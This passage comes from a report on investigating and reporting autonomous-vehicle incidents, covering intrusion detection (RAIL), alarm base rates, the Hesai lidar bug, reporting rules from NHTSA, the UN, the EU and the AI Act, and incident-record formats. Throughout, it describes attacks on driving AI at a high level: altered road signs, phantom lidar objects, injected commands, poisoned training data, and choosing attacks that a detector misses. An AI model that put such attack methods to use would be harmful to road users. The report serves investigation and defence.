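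A rule that required cars to save every trajectory the planner considers would need little storage, but a rule that required uncompressed camera images would need far more. For example, a planner might compare 15 candidate trajectories ten times a second, each with 30 points described by four 4-byte numbers. That would produce 7,200 bytes per cycle, or about 2 megabytes in 30 seconds. Over the same period, eight cameras each taking ten 2-megapixel colour images a second would produce about 14 gigabytes of uncompressed data. Compression greatly reduces this, but it can also blur the fine patterns on which some attacks depend.

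Operators may store far more data than the rules require, because they need it to improve their software. For this extra data, investigators depend on what the operator chose to save and is willing to hand over. This can be a problem if the operator has a preference about whether the event is found to be an attack or a failure.

### Detecting an intrusion while the car drives

A car could also look for attacks as they happen and log its suspicions. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a system of this kind called RAIL. It watches three cues and scores each from 0 to 1:

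- how far the car's actual path curves away from its planned route
- how soon the car would hit the most threatening object
- how unusual the lidar's distance measurements are compared with clean data

RAIL combines the cues into an intrusion risk score:

$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{3} (1 - w_i r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for each cue and $w_i$ is its learned weight, with the three weights adding up to 1. If $R$ passes a threshold, RAIL blends the planned action with a safer one, for instance by capping the speed, and a human can still take over. Wasif and colleagues say that one strong anomaly is enough to raise the score, but the increase can be small. With equal weights, one cue at its maximum and the others at zero give a score of only 0.33, and all three at their maximum give 0.70. The threshold therefore has to suit the weights.

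The team tested RAIL in the MetaDrive simulator against two attacks, each lasting 5 seconds and repeating every 30 seconds. One added false steering and speed commands of up to half the full range. The other inserted a phantom object into the lidar data 4 metres ahead. An attack counted as successful if the car crashed or left the road within 3 seconds of the attack's end.

| | No attack | False commands | Phantom object |
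|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in driving | 85% | 68% | 80% |
| Success rate of the attack | – | 34% | 11% |

RAIL handled the phantom object much better than the false commands. Wasif and colleagues report that it beat the other learning methods they tested, but the results cover only two attacks on a fixed schedule. RAIL's driving also varied with the simulator. In a different simulator, CARLA, it succeeded in only 41% of test drives without any attack, after a short training period.

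These headline figures measure how well the car drove under attack, not how often an alarm was right. RAIL cannot directly distinguish an attack from a fault. Wasif and colleagues say that the curvature cue rises with "faults or injected steering", and they describe their false commands as imitating faults in the car's electronics. This is reasonable for keeping passengers safe, because the car should slow down either way, but it is much less helpful for classifying the event afterwards.

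RAIL would also have little to detect in the roadworks case. A sticker on a sign barely changes the lidar's distance measurements, and a car that follows its route into the closed lane shows no mismatch in curvature. Only the time-to-collision cue would rise, once the car was already closing on the worker. RAIL's log could still help investigators, because it stores the scores and the chosen countermeasure at every step. A high curvature score, with the other two normal, would suggest a problem with the steering rather than the lidar.

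### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 1 anomaly in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector raises an alarm for 95% of attacks and for 1% of all other anomalies. A million anomalies then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The probability that an alarm is right is

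$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

An operator who recorded every alarm as an attack would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. For half of the alarms to come from real attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

A second detector of the same quality would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. The probability of an attack when both raised an alarm would then be about 47%. But a common cause such as thick smoke could trigger false alarms in both.

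The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of an attack more than ninetyfold, which is ample reason to save the raw data and send someone to look at the sign. The probability before the alarm can also be much higher in a particular place. If someone altered a sign in the same street last week, 1 anomaly in 100 there might be an attack, and the same alarm would then be right about 49% of the time. When there is no alarm, an attack is more likely than these figures imply, because an attacker who has studied the detector will choose an attack from the 5% it misses.

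### The Hesai lidar fault

Public accounts often mix a malfunction with suspicions of sabotage. In July 2026 the OECD's AI incident monitor carried an entry about Hesai, a Chinese company that makes lidars for many autonomous vehicles. *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* says that a firmware error disrupted several US fleets for more than 24 hours, and also reports warnings about stolen data and malware. The monitor classifies the entry as an "AI hazard". A reader could easily conclude that Hesai's lidars failed in July 2026 and that sabotage was a possible cause.

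The entry followed a CNBC investigation of 7 July 2026, in which an analyst from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies took part (FDD, *Chinese lidar maker with Nvidia ties accused of being cyber risk*, 2026). The only Hesai malfunction in accounts of that investigation is a leap-year bug from 29 February 2024, more than two years earlier. Early reports that day claimed that every vehicle with Hesai's lidar had lost its automated driving. Hesai replied that the bug affected two older lidar models for level 4 vehicles, not the model in ordinary passenger cars, and that it expected a complete fix within 24 hours (Pandaily, *Hesai Technology Addresses Lidar Products Bug*, 2024).

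The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company*, a summary of the CNBC investigation, still says that the bug froze every one of Hesai's sensors, directly after describing how attackers might hijack a lidar. Hesai has an interest in making the fault sound small, so its count of two models is not proof either. But the date, 29 February, is good evidence for a bug, because faulty handling of leap years is a familiar programming mistake and would stop identical sensors in unrelated fleets on the same day. A saboteur could also have chosen that date. An independent reading of the old firmware would settle whether the cause was a bug or sabotage.

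The suspicions about Hesai rest on different evidence. Quartz (2026) reports that Miroslav Pajic of Duke University showed CNBC that a compromised lidar can report objects that aren't there and hide real ones. His demonstrations show that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out on a Hesai customer. Hesai's chief executive, David Li, answered that the sensors cannot store data, that anyone can examine the firmware, and that cars also have cameras and radar. His point about storage is relevant to spying but not to sabotage, because malware can hide a pedestrian without storing a map.

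In August a US government laboratory was reportedly testing Chinese lidars for vulnerabilities. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* relays the story from TechCrunch, which cited two unnamed sources and noted that a mass shutdown is so far only a fear.

On this evidence, the 2024 event was a conventional software bug that made the sensors unavailable, not an attack or an ML failure. The fear that lidars could be hijacked concerns a possible vulnerability and deserves a separate record.

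The monitor mixed the two again a few weeks later. OECD's *Geely Recalls Nearly 93,000 Vehicles Over AI LiDAR Malfunction* (2026) combines a Chinese recall over damaged power chips in lidars from another supplier, RoboSense, with the US security tests. This time the label is "incident", although the explanation mentions only potential injuries, which would make the recall a hazard under the OECD's definition.

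### The label "cause undetermined"

Official statements can also leave the cause of an incident unclear even when they appear to name it. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities attributed the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan to a "system malfunction". That phrase does not identify which part failed or why, and it does not rule out an attack.

In such cases the honest provisional label is "cause undetermined". It should come with a list of the steps that investigators have completed, because "undetermined after replay, software checks and a site inspection" is a much stronger statement than "undetermined" on the day of the crash. Whoever receives the report can then judge how much the label is worth. For the roadworks crash, the following findings would justify changing it:

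| Finding | New label |
|---|---|
| The same software misreads clean signs of this type, and the training data contained very few of them | Failure without an attack, unless there are signs of poisoning |
| The car misreads the sign only with the sticker, and footage shows someone placing stickers to confuse cars | Attack |
| The car misreads the sign only with the sticker, which turns out to be an advertisement | Failure without an attack |
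| The planner's weights differ from the release, and access records show an intruder changing them | Attack |
| The planner's weights differ from the release, and the update log shows an interrupted installation | Failure without an attack |
| The training data contains planted examples that make the model misread this type of sign | Attack |
| Someone altered the sign on purpose, but a properly trained network would have read it correctly | Attack, with poor training as a second cause |

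Most of these rows need evidence of what produced the wrong plan and of whether a person intended it. Replay and testing can show what produced the plan within days. Establishing intent may require camera footage, access records or a confession, and may never be possible. An operator should keep the data from undetermined cases for longer than usual. If an audit finds planted examples in a training set two years later, someone will have to re-examine every unexplained crash in which a model trained on that set was driving.

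## Who must be told, and what the report should say

Reporting deadlines are often set in days, but finding out whether someone attacked a car can take months, so the first report usually leaves the cause open. Whether anyone has to report depends on the kind of event each law covers. The main US order covers crashes, one UN regulation covers cyberattacks, newer EU and UN rules cover safety-relevant occurrences, and the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents.

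### Crashes reported to NHTSA

The main US reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which binds the manufacturers and operators the agency has named and runs until April 2028. Under the order, a crash is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything if its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's impact. The order applies if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a company must still report a crash if the ADS handed over control a few seconds earlier.

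The company has five calendar days to report a crash to NHTSA if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs a tow. Reports of less serious ADS crashes are due by the 15th of the following month. These crashes must be reported if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must be reported only if the autonomous car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash in any form, including a press report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The penalty for failing to report is up to $27,874 per violation per day.

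Both roadworks crashes must be reported within five days because the car hit a person on foot in each. The order also applies to prototypes, which the four ISO documents do not cover.

None of these triggers depends on the cause. A company that suspected an attack could say so in the form's free-text narrative, but it can ask NHTSA to keep that narrative confidential. The only other entries it can ask to keep confidential are the version of the automation and whether the car was inside its ODD. NHTSA might therefore learn of a suspected attack that is never made public.

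The company must update a five-day report if it receives materially new information for the narrative or certain other entries, but it has no such duty for monthly reports. If an audit later traced a minor collision in a monthly report to poisoned training data, the order would not require the company to correct the report.

NHTSA answered fourteen comments on the order in its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, and kept the order unchanged. It declined to add near misses because they would increase the reporting burden. It also defended the rule for minor damage, which it designed to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary autonomous car. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to such crashes, but it expects to learn little from them.

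That choice affects whether a needless stop must be reported. Suppose an autonomous car brakes for a phantom object and the driver behind runs into the car, causing $800 of damage. The autonomous car struck nothing, so nobody has to report the crash. If the car blocks an ambulance without a collision, the order doesn't apply.

NHTSA also gets information from other sources, such as consumer complaints and the press. Manufacturers must also report safety defects even without a crash, which is how the Zoox car that drove into smoke entered the public record. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so the thresholds could still change.

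### Cyberattacks under UN Regulation No. 155

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, which the EU and many other countries require before a vehicle model can be sold. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicle types for cyberattacks, threats and vulnerabilities. It must report the results at least once a year, or more often if relevant, to the approval authority or the technical service that runs its tests. The report must include relevant information on new attacks and confirm that the protective measures still work. If the report or the manufacturer's response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw its approval of the manufacturer's cybersecurity management.

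The duty does not depend on harm, so it can cover the near miss involving an attack. It can also cover the red team's test finding, because the monitoring includes vulnerabilities. But the regulation sets no deadline for reporting an individual attack, so an attack in February might not be reported until the following January, long after the altered sign has gone.

It is also uncertain whether an altered road sign counts. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any of those components. An authority could reply that the sticker works only because it makes the car's electronics produce a wrong result. The authority's reading fits the rule's purpose better, but a manufacturer that preferred the other could leave evasion attacks out of its report.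 This doubt doesn't apply to malware like RoboTack, because it runs inside the vehicle.

### Safety-relevant occurrences

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the EU's rules for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles. It defines an occurrence as a safety-relevant event involving a vehicle with an ADS. An occurrence is critical if the ADS was engaged during a collision in which someone needed medical attention, the damage exceeded a threshold, or an airbag deployed. The manufacturer must promptly notify the type-approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the European Commission of any critical occurrence.

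The manufacturer must report some other occurrences that it needs to remedy, and those reports are due within one month. A yearly report to the authority that granted the approval covers a broader list of occurrences, with a separate entry for cybersecurity. Non-critical occurrences include emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision. If an attacked car brakes hard and stops a metre short of a worker, the event should therefore appear in the yearly report, provided that the manufacturer notices it.

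Like Regulation No. 155, the new UN regulation on automated driving systems works through type approval. The manufacturer monitors its vehicles in service and reports safety-relevant occurrences to the approval authority, reporting serious ones sooner. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the manufacturer of a robotaxi that operates only there has no type-approval authority to report to.

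Rules based on occurrences work better for corrupted plans than rules based on crashes, because a wrong manoeuvre can qualify before it hurts anyone. They also leave more to the manufacturer's judgement. A deployed airbag is hard to miss, but the company must decide whether braking late on an empty street affected safety.

### Why the AI Act's reporting duty does not reach type-approved cars

The AI Act seems the obvious law for a failed planner. Article 73, whose text ETSI reproduces in its specification, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline depends on the outcome:

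- 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, as the general limit
- 10 days if a person has died
- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider may first submit an incomplete report. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would suit robotaxis well, since an over-the-air update can erase the software that was driving during the incident.

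The reporting duties in Article 73 do not apply to type-approved cars. Under Article 2(2), only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, Section B, and Article 73 is not one of those articles. The listed laws include Regulation (EU) 2018/858, on the approval of motor vehicles, and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on their general safety.

The Act affects cars indirectly. Under Articles 107 and 109, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. These requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter, so the Commission does not have to include it in vehicle law.

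The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes little difference to type-approved cars, because their exclusion from Article 73 does not depend on a date.

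Article 73 could still apply to AI outside the vehicle. The Act itself lists safety components used in managing road traffic as high-risk. If such a system gave two crossing streets a green light at once and an autonomous car injured someone, the system's provider might have to report it, but probably not before December 2027. The car's manufacturer would report under vehicle law.

### Three cases under five regimes

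The table applies each regime to the three roadworks cases that happened on a road. It assumes that the injured worker goes to hospital and that each regime covers the car, although no single journey would fall under all of them.

| Regime | Attack with injury | ML failure with injury | Attack that ends in a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Yes, within five days | Yes, within five days | No |
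| UN Regulation No. 155 | Yes, at least yearly, if an altered sign counts as a cyberattack | No, unless it reveals a vulnerability | Yes, at least yearly, on the same condition |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Yes, promptly | Yes, promptly | Probably, in the yearly report |
| New UN regulation on automated driving | Yes, as a serious occurrence | Yes, as a serious occurrence | Probably, as a less serious occurrence |
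| AI Act, Article 73 | No, the car is excluded | No, the car is excluded | No, the car is excluded |

Without the exclusion, the two crashes would be serious incidents under the AI Act only if the worker suffered serious harm. The near miss would not qualify, because the Act requires an actual outcome.

The five regimes cover injury cases well, but their weakest point is what authorities learn about the cause. Four have reporting triggers that do not depend on whether anyone attacked the car. The fifth, Regulation No. 155, requires a report only when there is an attack, a threat or a vulnerability. A crash whose cause stays unknown can therefore be recorded as an ordinary crash and never as a possible attack.

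Authorities may also receive information about one event in two separate reports. In Europe, a manufacturer could report the injury promptly as a critical occurrence and mention the altered sign months later in its cybersecurity report. Unless the reports share a reference number, someone has to notice that they concern the same event.

In the United States, no one has to report a near miss caused by an attack unless the manufacturer decides that it reveals a safety defect. The same is true of a harmless stop that someone provoked to test how a fleet reacts. An attacker could try several signs on several cars, and the operator would not have to report any of the attempts until one hurt someone.

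### Separate records for the weakness and the event

The taxonomy of Bieringer and colleagues could fill part of this gap, because it records why a system went wrong as well as what harm followed. It has separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents, and each record has a number and lists the numbers of the records linked to it. If five cars misread the same type of altered sign, the operator would file one vulnerability record and five incident records. If a weak detector and an unprotected camera connection were both necessary for a crash, the operator would link one incident record to two vulnerability records.

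The vulnerability record has 17 fields. Some identify the model and its version, its intended use, and the origin of its data, weights and code. Others cover the hardware, the method of attack, and whether the attack targeted only the model or also other parts of the system. The origins matter because a manufacturer may have started from a public dataset or another developer's weights, and other models built from them could have the same weakness.

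The incident record has 18 fields, and four of them are especially useful for a corrupted plan:

- **Access** lists who could reach the model, its inputs and its training data. For the altered sign, the answer for inputs is anyone on the street.
- **Intent** asks for evidence that someone purposely caused the incident by targeting the system's security.
- **Harm** covers injury, financial loss, damage to objects, infrastructure or nature, and violations of rights.
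- **Generalisation** asks whether other AI systems could be affected. For a robotaxi, the first answer concerns the rest of the fleet.

Other fields record the security measures in place and any fail-safe, such as a human who could step in. A fail-safe that worked is worth recording too, since it may be the only reason an event was minor.

Six of the twelve experts the team consulted suggested the intent field. The field is important because the companion paper defines AI security incidents as incidents caused by attacks. It needs an "unknown" option in addition to the sample answers "Yes" and "No", or an unexplained crash will look like one in which investigators have ruled out an attack.

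### How consistently people fill it in

A shared format helps only if different people describe the same event in similar ways. Two of the authors first coded 16 incidents and revised the questions. Three authors then applied the improved version to five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that coders share by the number of different labels they used altogether:

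$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two coders each assign six labels and have five in common, they have used seven different labels, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The team's mean was also 0.71, with individual incidents between 0.65 and 0.78. Coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less experience than the third, and they also disagreed about whether an incident would generalise to other systems.

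The result is encouraging but limited. The coders had helped design the taxonomy, there were only five incidents, and the index does not correct for chance agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since three people can copy the same mistake from a press report. A better test for vehicles would have engineers from different companies label the same crash logs.

Bieringer and colleagues also had ChatGPT fill in the taxonomy for cases from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so they recommend using language models to help human coders, not replace them. The OECD's monitor publishes machine-written summaries, and its confused entry on Hesai's lidars supports that caution.

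More seriously, the taxonomy excludes systems with several models or components, which leaves out most autonomous vehicles. Only a car driven end to end by a single neural network would clearly fit. The team is working on an extension.

Until then, an operator could file one incident for the whole ADS and use the existing links to connect it to a separate vulnerability record for each component that contributed. The links cannot show the order of events, for instance that the detector missed a van, the tracker dropped it and the planner then accelerated. The operator would have to put that sequence in the comments.

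### ETSI's format and the ISO/IEC draft

ETSI has published a more general format. The first part of its specification describes a directory where organisations list the locations of their incident records and reporting standards. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out the format of the record and follows the OECD's reporting framework.

| | ETSI's common record | Taxonomy of Bieringer and colleagues |
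|---|---|---|
| Fields | 30, of which 8 are mandatory | 18 for an incident and 17 for a vulnerability, with the mandatory ones still undecided |
| Near miss | Yes, as a hazard | No, under the 2026 definition |
| Signs of an attack | One optional field on intentionality | Fields for intent, access, method of attack and security measures |
| Several AI systems | One optional field | Not covered |
| Underlying weakness | Optional notes on the model and its training data | A separate, linked record |

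ETSI's format is therefore better for recording near misses in cars with many AI components, while the taxonomy is better for recording how someone could have caused them. ETSI's planned third part, on security, could combine the two.

The common record's options for severity list "incident" twice and omit "AI disaster", which the first part defines. Its options for how an AI system relates to an event include human error and misuse but not an attack, so reporters have to add that as free text.

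ISO/IEC 25870 is still a draft standard, so operators cannot yet rely on its fields. Bieringer and colleagues observe that draft standards for AI incident reporting generally build on the OECD's 29 fields, none of which focuses on attackers or their capabilities. If ISO/IEC 25870 builds on those fields too, it will need a security supplement, as ETSI's format does.

### A specimen report

The following report combines the two formats for the earlier braking example, in which a vehicle whose planner brakes 1.5 seconds late hits a stationary car. The details of the investigation and the fleet are invented. Its cause field appears in neither format. For brevity, it omits the format's version number, the submitter's details and the link to supporting material, all of which ETSI requires.

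| Field | Format | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | ETSI | Robotaxi hits stationary car after braking late |
| Description | ETSI | At 20 m/s, the ADS braked 1.5 s later than it should have and hit the car at 6.3 m/s |
| Relation of AI to the event | ETSI | Direct cause |
| AI systems involved | ETSI | Object detector and planner, with their version numbers |
| Severity and type of harm | ETSI | Incident, damage to property |
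| Resulting harm | Taxonomy | Dented bodywork on both cars, nobody hurt |
| Security impact | Taxonomy | Loss of integrity, because the plan was wrong |
| Access | Taxonomy | Training data and weights: the perception team. Vehicle software: the update team. Scene in front of the cameras: anyone |
| Security measures | Taxonomy | Signed software updates, no encryption between camera and computer |
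| Fail-safe measures | Taxonomy | Emergency braking, which used the same detector and also reacted late |
| Attacker's intent | Taxonomy | Unknown |
| Cause | Added | Undetermined after replay and a software check. Site inspection and audit of the training data still to come |
| Generalisation | Taxonomy | All 1,000 cars with this detector, other developers' cars unknown |
| Linked vulnerability | Taxonomy | Detector is slow to recognise cars with large roof loads |

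A form can include both "direct cause" and "undetermined" without contradiction, because the first means that the ADS caused the collision and the second means that nobody yet knows why the ADS went wrong. If the form had only the first entry, readers might assume that the investigation was over.

The vulnerability entry does not imply an attack either, since the driver with the roof load may only have been moving house. Engineers can restrict or repair the detector before they know the cause. If they later find that someone planted images in the training data, they need to update only the report's entries for intent, cause and vulnerability.

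If the planner had braked 1.0 second late, the car would have stopped 6.7 metres short. Most of the entries would stay the same, but the severity would be "hazard" and nobody would have suffered harm. ETSI requires an entry for the type of harm, so the reporter would have to enter the damage that could have happened and explain this in the description. NHTSA would require a report of the collision by the 15th of the following month, or within five days if a car needed a tow, but would not require a report of the near miss.

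### The burden of reporting

Some early readers of the taxonomy called it bureaucratic and objected that it asks for information the reporter may not know or the company may not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that organisations can use a subset of the fields. They also suggest filling in some entries automatically from model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models. A committee or a risk management team could assess the harm if the reporter can't.

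NHTSA's figures indicate roughly how much work a simpler form requires. The agency estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. It expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year from 67 companies. Including updates, that is about 166 hours per company, or roughly four working weeks for one person. For all reports, including those on driver assistance, NHTSA estimates a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 before it simplified the order. Some commenters disputed the estimates.

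If a fuller record took eight hours to complete, operators would need 43,400 hours to cover all 5,425 crashes. They would need about 870 hours if they completed it only for the one crash in fifty that showed signs of tampering or had no explanation. It therefore makes sense to file a short report for every event and add the security fields when the evidence warrants them.

### Trade secrets

The harder objection is that carmakers usually keep their models and training data confidential. Established vulnerability databases largely describe publicly available software, which other people can inspect, but Bieringer and colleagues accept that an AI vulnerability is difficult to share or reproduce without disclosing the model or its training data. They propose an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents and guide the organisations involved. This body could test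 a claim against a confidential model if companies trusted it or a law required them to cooperate.

Anonymous reporting may also help, but it is rare. Of nine databases and collections the team reviewed in June 2025, three took direct submissions and only one used anonymous reports. Anonymity would protect a robotaxi operator less than it would protect most companies, since the date, the city and a photograph of the car would usually identify the operator.

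Keeping two records reduces the conflict. An operator could publish the incident record, which describes what the car did and whom it harmed, and give the vulnerability record only to its suppliers, the authority and other companies that need to protect their cars. ETSI's directory supports this by letting an organisation list a collection of records and restrict who may open it.

NHTSA decided in advance which facts can be kept secret by limiting confidentiality claims to three entries and publishing the rest. A company has to justify each claim. The same approach could work for security reports, but they should also have a separate public entry stating whether an attack was confirmed, ruled out or still possible. Under NHTSA's present order, that finding can be withheld along with the narrative. Model weights, training data and details that would let someone repeat an attack could stay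 confidential.
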